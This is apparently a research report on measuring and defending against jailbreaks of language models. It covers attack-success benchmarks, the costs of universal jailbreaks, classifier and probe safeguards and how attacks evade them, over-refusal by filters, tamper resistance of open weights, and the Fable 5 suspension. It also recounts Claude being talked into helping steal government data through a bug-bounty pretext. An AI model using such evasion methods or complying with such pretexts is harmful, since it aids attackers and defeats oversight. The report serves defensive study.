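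The benchmark's main result is the difference between safety scores with and without jailbreaks, so false alarms that are equally common in both conditions cancel out. MLCommons tested 39 text models both ways with the same judge, and 35 of them got lower grades under attack. But the judge's errors also shrink the measured difference, to 1 − 0.171 − 0.297 = 0.53 of its true size if the error rates stay the same under attack. The average safety score fell by about 20%, and the true fall could have been considerably larger. MLCommons did not publish the models' names, so the results don't help anyone choose between them.

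### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

Timm and colleagues tested flagship models from four companies through their APIs between late June and mid-July 2026. They used 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Of the more than 100 million possible combinations of these techniques, they tried 1,000 chosen at random and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

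The test set contained 360 requests, with 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for specialised information with little or no legitimate use in that form, and outside experts reviewed these requests. The other half stated a harmful purpose more openly.

A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per area, then on 24. They ran the full set only if the combination worked on at least half of the requests both times. This screening probably missed few universal jailbreaks, since a combination with a 75% success rate has only about a 3% chance of failing on more than half of eight requests.

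| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The red-teamer's experience made a large difference. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The red-teamer had not tailored the combinations to any model, so a more focused effort might have found more. Both searches were most successful in the same areas, which suggests that the red-teamer exploited existing weak points more efficiently than the random search but did not find new ones.

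Even the weaker models resisted jailbreaks better in biology. Random search found no universal jailbreak there for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert combinations produced ten for the earlier Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

The judge's errors probably made the counts too low. With FAR.AI's average error rates, a jailbreak that really worked on 90% of requests would get a measured rate of only 69% and fail the 75% test. It would need a true rate of about 98% to pass. These figures are rough because the errors are unlikely to be spread evenly over requests. False positives are too rare to turn a weak combination into an apparent universal jailbreak.

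### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the cost of the search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. *TRACE* (2026) uses a similar calculation to compare defences:

cost per success = average spending per request / attack success rate

An attacker who spends $2 per request and succeeds 40% of the time pays an average of $5 per success. A defence that lowers the success rate to 10% quadruples that cost to $20.

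An attacker may need only one jailbreak but has to test it enough to trust it. Timm and colleagues estimated the cost for an attacker who screens combinations cheaply and then tests the promising ones on about 100 requests. They also accounted for many successful combinations being near-duplicates. Outside biology, the cost was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the area, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the screening, an attacker would pay up to $954 for Grok 4.5 and about $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Different assumptions changed the costs, but the models stayed in the same order.

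All of these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes them as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not as market prices.

The $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in every 1,000 such combinations would. An attacker would then expect to spend at least $14,000 on this kind of search. The bound would have been higher if FAR.AI had tried more combinations without success. A different kind of attack could still succeed for less.

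This limitation matters because FAR.AI used only static attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise a prompt in response to the target's replies, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. They also tested only chat replies, not agents, which can take unsafe steps and still end with a harmless-looking reply. The zeros are good evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist ready-made attacks, but little evidence of how they would fare against a determined expert.

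Companies have released newer models since July. The security company Gray Swan publishes the results of its safety tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its tests on chemical and biological weapons cover 54 models and use single prompts and longer conversations. The tracker reports the chance that one attempt succeeds. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, that chance was 5.7% on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological weapons in November 2026. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 1.4% on chemical weapons.

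If attempts were independent, the chemical figures would imply a 44% chance of at least one success in ten attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and a 13% chance on GPT-6.2 Astra. These numbers aren't comparable with FAR.AI's, which are counts of reusable techniques. A model could fail 5.7% of single attempts even if no technique worked against it on 75% of requests.

### How long experts need

A static test cannot measure how well a model resists people who keep changing their approach. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests by experts who do this. For at least some kinds of harmful request, they needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier. The institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

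In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) said that the older model in the comparison took about ten minutes to jailbreak and the newer one more than seven hours. The time also varied within a single model, from about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse to ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

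Davies called time a "pretty rough metric". The team broke the older model with a public attack they already knew, so the ten minutes included little or no searching. The time also depends on the testers' skill, which improves with practice. So a model that takes seven hours to break today may be better protected than one that took seven hours in 2025.

Davies attributed the progress mainly to companies' investment in classifiers and safety training. In data from a public attack competition, models with higher scores on a difficult science test were only slightly more robust. The science scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, according to the talk's published summary). This fits Panfilov and colleagues' results for early Llama models and gives some reason to doubt that more capable models will become resistant without further work.

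The same summary states that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies did not give this figure in the talk, and said only that there had been much less progress where attackers can change the weights. A single ratio is also hard to interpret because many attackers can download a copy of an open-weight model with its refusals already removed.

The institute broke every system it tested, but this does not contradict FAR.AI's zeros. The institute's experts could spend hours adapting their attacks, and they tested older models, released no later than October 2025.

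### Measuring computation

Counting attempts treats them all as equally expensive, but one step of GCG takes far more work than sending one handwritten prompt. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore measure attacks in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Processing L tokens with a model of N parameters takes about

2 × N × L

operations. A model with 7 billion parameters that writes 300 tokens uses about 4.2 trillion, or 4.2 teraFLOPs. The researchers add up the work of the target, the judge and any attacker model, then plot the success rate against the total. Their main summary figure is the computation needed to succeed on half of the requests.

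One study tested ten small open models with GCG, PAIR and a set of fixed templates. The results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, on 200 HarmBench requests with up to ten steps per attack, show that resistance depends on the type of attack.

| Model size (parameters) | GCG: teraFLOPs to reach 50% | GCG: success after ten steps | Templates: teraFLOPs to reach 50% | Templates: success after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
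| 0.5 billion | 20 | 99% | 8 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 13 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 23 | 94% |

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model well against attacks that need a lot of computation and poorly against those that need little. GCG needed 20 times as much computation against the largest model as against the smallest, but most of that increase comes from running a larger model. Each GCG step runs the target model more than 100 times, so a model about 15 times as large makes each step take about 15 times as much computation. The fall in GCG's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model is harder to break.

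More computation doesn't always help the attacker. When Ehghaghi and colleagues built GCG strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and sent them to the newer Qwen3-8B, the success rate rose quickly and then levelled off at about 15%. They infer that the quality of the strings and the target's resistance set the limit. However, their ten-step search allowed only 1,280 candidate strings per request, far fewer than in the original GCG work, so a longer search might have succeeded more often.

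Their results also show that extra training can reduce resistance. The developers of Tulu 3, an open model, released a copy from each stage of training. The templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the model had learned from example answers, 67% after it was trained on people's preferences, and 90% after a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. In another model, safety training reduced PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this training covered ordinary language but not the strings that GCG produces, which is another case of mismatched generalisation.

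*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a simpler adjustment that gives a successful attack a lower score the more queries it took. Neither method accounts for how dangerous the reply is, which separate severity ratings are meant to measure.

### Do jailbroken models lose ability?

A reply can satisfy a judge and still be wrong or useless. In 2025 Nikolić and colleagues introduced the term "jailbreak tax" for the share of a model's performance that a jailbreak destroys:

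loss = (normal score − jailbroken score) / normal score

Nikolić and colleagues measured how much performance models lose when they answer under a jailbreak, testing eight attacks on Llama 3.1 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku with mathematics and biology questions. The loss is relative to the original score, so a fall from 60% to 40% is a loss of one third. It was close to zero for fine-tuning and many-shot prompts but over 90% for some attacks that rewrite the request, such as PAIR and TAP. If such large losses were general, attack success rates would greatly overstate the danger.

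Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found much smaller losses in newer models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured the models' accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for an answer and kept the best result, since an attacker would do the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at maximum length, lost 7.7%.

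Most of the jailbreaks disguised the request with a cipher, which weaker models often failed to decode. Stronger models could decode the request and still answer it. Some jailbreaks reduce a model's performance very little. For example, an automated attack that evades Anthropic's deployed classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's performance by just 2%.

Jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that required more reasoning. Averaged over the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 12.0% on a biology test that relies mostly on recall. Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive because they had only five tests. In a preliminary experiment on a task for agents, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful lost 40% of its performance on average under some of the jailbreaks.

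The earlier and later findings are compatible, since they involve different models and mostly different attacks. Zhu and colleagues did not include PAIR or TAP, so their results don't show that the 90% losses have disappeared. They also used harmless questions, studied only Claude models, and included many jailbreaks that current classifiers would block. They recommend that developers not count on a loss of ability when arguing that a model is safe.

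Timm and colleagues cite this work when discussing why they did not check the accuracy of the harmful replies in FAR.AI's comparison. It offers reasonable support for that choice with short factual answers from strong models, but much less with long technical instructions, because a multiple-choice test cannot show whether every step in a procedure is right.

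## How do defences differ between hosted models and public weights?

A provider can put safeguards around a hosted model, but someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without them. Only safeguards built into the weights remain, and retraining may remove those too.

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), from the AI governance research group GovAI, describes five kinds of safeguard: filtering of pretraining data, post-training, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. Data filtering and post-training change the model itself, so a downloaded copy includes them. Monitoring and access control exist only where a company runs the model for its users. Evaluations can inform the decision to publish the weights, but they don't protect the model after release.

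### The layers around a hosted model

Safety training is the innermost layer of defence. Xu and colleagues point out that it adds very little overhead to each reply once training is done, but developers have to repeat it for every new model. It also fails to stop many jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 86% succeeded when safety training was the only defence. That figure is high partly because the researchers had first discarded prompts that failed even on a model with no safety training.

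Input screening uses a separate classifier to check the prompt and can block it before the model responds. Some defences alter the prompt instead, for example by rewording it or adding a reminder of the safety rules. An input classifier can miss a request whose meaning becomes clear only when the model answers it, and a small classifier may fail to detect a disguised request that the larger model can decode.

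A provider can also monitor the model while it works. If the model writes out its reasoning, a second model can read it and may find a disguised request restated in plain words. This does not work if the model answers immediately or if the reasoning leaves out what matters. The provider can read the model's activations whether or not it writes out its reasoning. A probe, which is a simple formula that turns activations into a harm score, can work even after a jailbreak has suppressed refusal, because the model's internal sign of harm sometimes remains. Developers have to train a new probe for each model, and Mia and colleagues warn that attackers may find ways around a fixed detector.

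Output screening checks the model's reply. An attacker can disguise a request in many ways, but the reply is useful only if it contains the forbidden information in a form the attacker can recover. Chat services usually show a reply as the model writes it, so an output classifier has to assess unfinished text and stop the reply partway. The classifier can miss material that looks harmless without the question that prompted it, and it can't take back what the user has already read.

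The provider of a hosted model can look for attacks across an account's conversations and close the account. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began storing all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including that of business customers, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. A provider can also give vetted customers looser rules. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, only to selected partners. Account enforcement is slow, so harmful replies may go out before anyone notices, and a banned user may be able to open another account. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale.

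Luo and Han tested how well some of these layers combine, using 15 defences that screen prompts, alter prompts or screen replies. No single defence was best against every attack, and well-chosen combinations gave much more protection with little loss of usefulness. But combined filters also wrongly block more harmless requests. If any one of three filters can block a request, and each wrongly blocks a different 1% of harmless requests, the system wrongly blocks 3% of them.

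### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of classifiers around a hosted model. Sharma and colleagues call their method "constitutional" because it starts from a list of rules in plain language. The rules describe forbidden content, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals, and allowed content, such as school chemistry. A language model writes thousands of example requests and replies from these rules. The researchers use software to translate the examples, reword them and apply known jailbreaks, then train one classifier for prompts and another for replies. To cover a new danger, they can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

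After each new token, the output classifier estimates

p(the full reply will be harmful | the tokens so far)

and stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports, none of which covered all ten questions. One report seemed to succeed at first, but only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply.

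The prototype was strong partly because it was extremely cautious, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But people had spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, so the paper does not show that one system could both withstand determined human attackers and keep refusals low. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty on its first-generation classifiers had found one universal jailbreak.

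The researchers also measured how much each layer contributed, using a sample of the participants' prompts.

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model gave few harmful answers, probably because the participants had often changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers. The sample is therefore a poor measure of safety training in general. Within it, the output classifier caught about three-quarters of what the input classifier had missed.

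Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a complicated project needs many correct answers. In a simplified version of their argument, an attack gets each answer with probability 0.6 and the project needs N answers, so the chance of getting them all is

0.6^N

which is about 0.6% for ten answers. This probably makes the defence look better than it is, since an attacker can try a failed question again or find some of the answers elsewhere.

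### Cheaper classifiers that read the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next generation of classifiers. Further testing had found attacks that got past the first generation, although two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The researchers replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads each reply together with the preceding conversation. This worked better but cost 50% more to run, so they looked for savings.

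They first reduced computation by using a cascade, in which a small classifier reads everything and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which decides whether to block it. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because each one only leads to a second check. In this version, about 10% of traffic went to the larger classifier. OpenAI similarly uses a fast classifier to check first whether a conversation is about biology.

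The final system replaced the small classifier with a probe, which reuses activations that the model has already computed. For each token t, the probe computes a score

z(t) = w · a(t) + b

where a(t) is the list of activations and w and b are numbers learned in training. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

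The probe has to judge a conversation before it is complete, which makes training awkward. Two conversations can begin with the same harmless question, and only one of them turns harmful later. The training labels describe whole conversations, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens and giving each position a weight proportional to

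exp(average score / τ)

where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Positions where the probe sees no harm then count for very little, so it can rate the shared opening as harmless without a penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large penalty, which is appropriate because a single alarm can cut off the rest of a reply.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the best probe let through about 1.4%, nearly matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It flagged harmless scientific requests more often, however. The probe and the classifier also tended to make different mistakes, more so than two ordinary classifiers did, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the decision depends on a weighted sum of their scores:

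final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four systems, each time with eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Cost of the safeguards (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities / attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
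|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and plausible. If the first-generation safeguards added about 23.7% to the cost of running a model, as the earlier paper reported, the newest ones would add less than 1%. The refusal rate improved less than the paper's comparison suggests. The paper compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the first-generation system's rate was only 0.073% in the paper's own tests.

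The evidence that the newest system is the hardest to break is weaker because it depends on a single vulnerability. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If attempts were independent, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the bounty's rules and questions changed over time.

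In about 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found an attack on the newest system that worked on all eight questions. Bounty participants had not found one for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Attacks adapted to a specific defence have broken many published defences, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence that a defence works until skilled attackers have had time to work on that system.

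### The safety margin for Claude Fable 5

Any classifier makes mistakes near the boundary between what it allows and what it blocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately moves this boundary so that its classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra area the "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

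Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and dangerous ones usually score above 0.8. With the threshold at 0.8, a disguise that lowers the score by 0.1 would let some dangerous requests through. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier would still block those requests, because they would score at least 0.7. The disguise would work only for requests that originally scored between 0.5 and 0.6, which are probably harmless. A lower threshold therefore catches more harmful requests and makes minor jailbreaks less useful, though a jailbreak that lowers scores a great deal can still succeed.

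In a later post, Anthropic explained how this works for cybersecurity. The classifiers should block clearly harmful uses, such as writing ransomware. They should also block high-risk work with legitimate purposes, such as developing exploits, because the company can't yet tell reliably who is asking. They should allow everyday tasks such as debugging and installing security patches. The margin covers much of the work in between, such as looking for software flaws that other models could find just as well. Some everyday tasks fall into it by mistake.

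The margin inconveniences harmless users. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% in the table above, because it counts sessions instead of individual requests and covers many more topics. If the safeguards triggered in exactly 5% of sessions and one session in 10,000 were dangerous, at most one flagged session in 500 would be dangerous. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. Anthropic reduces the inconvenience by passing blocked requests to a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) and telling the user.

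A company can narrow the margin by refining its classifier, as Anthropic did for biology. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including questions about health and schoolwork. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists gained little. In contrast, a classifier that Anthropic trained in June to stop one reported bypass blocked it more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

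Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours. FAR.AI's search also found none. One outside tester sent the model single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. However, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during brief testing before the launch. These results don't isolate the effect of the margin, because Fable 5 also had new classifiers and other safeguards.

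### Safeguards inside public weights

A company that runs an open-weight model as a service can add most of these layers, but they protect only the copy it hosts. Mia and colleagues note, for example, that a user who runs a model locally can remove protective text that the developer adds to each prompt. To make misuse harder for such a user, the developer has to change the weights.

Ordinary safety training teaches a model not to answer dangerous questions but leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. Unlearning methods try to suppress the knowledge itself after pretraining. According to Mia and colleagues, one of these methods, Eraser, protects only against the harmful topics on its list. Another method edits selected layers to strengthen refusals but does not remove the harmful knowledge.

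To try to keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons, a developer can run a classifier over the pretraining data and remove documents on that subject. An attacker who later removes the model's refusals gains less, because the model never learned the filtered material. The attacker would have to teach it the subject, which requires suitable documents and more training than removing refusals does.

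Filtering training data doesn't protect against information that the attacker puts in the prompt or that the model finds with a search tool. A capable model may also be able to work out some of the removed information from general science. The developer has to choose what to remove before an expensive training run, with little chance to correct mistakes later. If the filter removes too much, honest users lose useful knowledge. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Filtering is even harder to apply to cybersecurity, where finding a flaw to fix takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

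Tamper-resistant training takes a different approach and tries to make the safeguards hard to remove. During training, the developer repeatedly makes a copy of the model, retrains the copy as an attacker might, and measures how harmful it has become. The developer then adjusts the original so that the same retraining would achieve less. In outline, the training minimises

loss on ordinary tasks + λ × harmful ability after k steps of simulated retraining

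where λ sets how much the protection matters compared with ordinary usefulness. The second term distinguishes this from ordinary safety training, which looks only at how the model behaves before anyone tampers with it. The protection may not hold if a real attacker trains for more than k steps or uses a method that the developer did not simulate. It also does nothing to stop a prompt-based jailbreak unless the developer trains against those too.

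Any claim that a defence resists tampering needs to include how much retraining the defence withstood. Ordinary safety training is cheap to undo. Volkov reported a cost of under $0.50 to remove refusals from Llama 3 8B, so even if a defence made this a thousand times more expensive, it would still cost less than $500.

The number of attackers also matters with public weights, because only one of them has to succeed and share the result. A defence that stops 99% of people from retraining a model may delay the first altered copy, but it offers no protection once that copy is public. With a hosted model, each attacker still has to get past the provider's current safeguards.

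### Nine attacks and sixteen defences on an open model

In September 2026, Mia and colleagues compared 16 published defences on an agent whose replies came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model. They tested nine jailbreak attacks, each with the same 50 harmful requests. GPT-5-mini judged the replies, and people checked its judgements. The researchers also sent the agent 250 harmless prompts to measure how often it refused them. All 16 defences operate while the system is running, so the results are relevant to a company that hosts an open model and keeps its defences switched on.

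Without any added defence, the attacks succeeded 34% of the time on average. The table shows how eight of the defences changed that.

| Defence | What it does | Average success of nine attacks | AutoDAN | Harmless prompts refused | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.0% | 76% | 8.0% | 13.6 |
| Prompt Guard | Screens the prompt | 0.0% | 0% | 100.0% | 14.2 |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the prompt | 0.7% | 0% | 33.2% | 41.5 |
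| JBShield | Monitors and adjusts activations | 3.6% | 20% | 87.6% | 11.0 |
| Aligner | Rewrites the reply | 4.2% | 2% | 16.4% | 93.5 |
| SafeProbing | Checks for harm as the model writes | 5.1% | 12% | 6.4% | 15.5 |
| Self-Reminder | Adds a safety reminder | 6.4% | 20% | 22.0% | 14.7 |
| Self-Eval | Has a model assess safety | 17.8% | 44% | 5.2% | 14.4 |
| SmoothLLM | Tries randomly altered prompts | 20.0% | 48% | 10.0% | 59.3 |

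Prompt Guard stopped every attack but also refused every harmless prompt, which made the agent unusable in this set-up. This may be due to how the researchers configured Prompt Guard. Another defence, Robust Aligned, also refused every harmless prompt, but 6.7% of the jailbreaks still succeeded.

SafeProbing offered the best balance in these tests. It reduced the average attack success rate from 34% to about 5% and added only two seconds per reply. It also refused four fewer of the 250 harmless prompts than the undefended agent did, but that difference could easily be chance. Only a defender with access to the model's internals can use SafeProbing.

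Mia and colleagues rank Self-Eval first overall for this model and the undefended agent second. The ranking combines safety, usefulness and speed, but it measures safety with plain harmful requests, which the undefended agent refused about 97% of the time. A defence therefore gains little in the ranking by stopping jailbreaks. Self-Eval let through more than three times as many jailbreaks as SafeProbing.

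The best defence also depended on the attack. ICD, which puts examples of safe behaviour in the prompt, reduced the success rate of one cipher-based attack from 40% to zero, but that of AutoDAN only from 76% to 66%. All nine attacks are general-purpose, so the low rates in the table don't measure how well a defence would work against an attack designed to defeat it.

The undefended agent's results don't support a conclusion about how access affects attack success. Mia and colleagues class both the most successful attack, AutoDAN (76%), and the least successful, GCG (0%), as white-box. The black-box attacks ranged from 2% to 62%. In describing the experiment, they don't say whether they optimised the AutoDAN and GCG prompts on this Llama model or on another one. If they optimised the GCG prompts on another model, the 0% result shows only that those prompts failed to transfer.

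Zero successes in 50 requests is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. In Luo and Han's tests, GCG prompts built on another model worked on 40% of requests to a Llama 3 model within 15 tries, compared with 22% for plain requests. Mia and colleagues may have used a different version of the model and a different number of tries, but GCG strings can work on at least some models of this generation.

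## What can be done once a working jailbreak is found?

No known defence stops every jailbreak, and it may be that none ever will. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The intuition, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, is that people can phrase the same request in endless ways, and a finite set of rules can't cover them all. Neither this proof nor Wolf and colleagues' theorem shows how hard it is to find a phrasing that works. Developers therefore need a plan for the jailbreaks that get through, and their options depend mainly on whether they still control the model.

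### Patching, banning and withdrawing

| Response | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Block the technique | The provider updates its classifiers or the model for every user at once | The developer can publish a corrected version, but old copies keep working |
| Act against the attacker | The provider can search its records and close accounts | The developer can't see what people do with their copies |
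| Withdraw the model | The provider can switch it off or limit it to vetted customers | The developer can stop distributing it, but can't delete copies |

Bloomberg reported that hackers used Claude to steal 150 gigabytes of data from four Mexican state agencies. According to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026), the hackers told the model they were taking part in a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards people for finding security flaws. Claude refused at first but complied after repeated follow-up prompts. After the theft, Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts, and it now feeds examples of such misuse back into Claude's training. These steps make further attempts harder.

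The developer of an open-weight model can do much less. Someone who wants to misuse the model has no reason to install a corrected version, and could remove the correction by fine-tuning. If the developer takes the files off a download site, anyone who has them can upload them somewhere else.

Even a provider that can patch a model may not do so. In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, and published the results in *Security Stress Test* (2026). A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged, and anyone with API access could use it. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested.

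### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, the less restricted version for selected partners. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, soon got past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was then in contact with White House officials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), which draws on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*.

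On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models, restricting who could receive or use them. The order took effect immediately and required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. A source familiar with the company told *Fortune* that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and no earlier warning of a national security threat, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

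Anthropic then worked with the government and Amazon to review the evidence, and trained the new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. In a letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the negotiations, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

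The suspension was possible only because both models ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. A similar order could have stopped a developer from distributing an open-weight model, but existing copies would have kept working. The suspension also cut off every user from both models, although the problem was one technique and the eventual fix was a single classifier.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

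The US government cited national security when it imposed the controls. According to Resilient Cyber, the worry is that malicious actors could jailbreak a frontier model into helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with senior officials that Amazon had found a narrow bypass, not a full jailbreak.

Anthropic later published test results to support this view. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small, inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin, where its classifiers block work that is probably harmless.

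If these results are right, the suspension kept very little from attackers, who could get the same output elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the conclusion. The tests also compared only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, so they can't rule out that the same technique, in more determined hands, would have got more out of Fable 5. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is a judgement about the safeguards as a whole, and a strong system can still have a serious hole. (Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post doesn't go that far.)

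Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, take a position between the two. They call the Fable 5 finding an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak" but say that limited jailbreaks in high-risk areas are still dangerous. Much of the disagreement arose because there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity.

### Anthropic's severity scale

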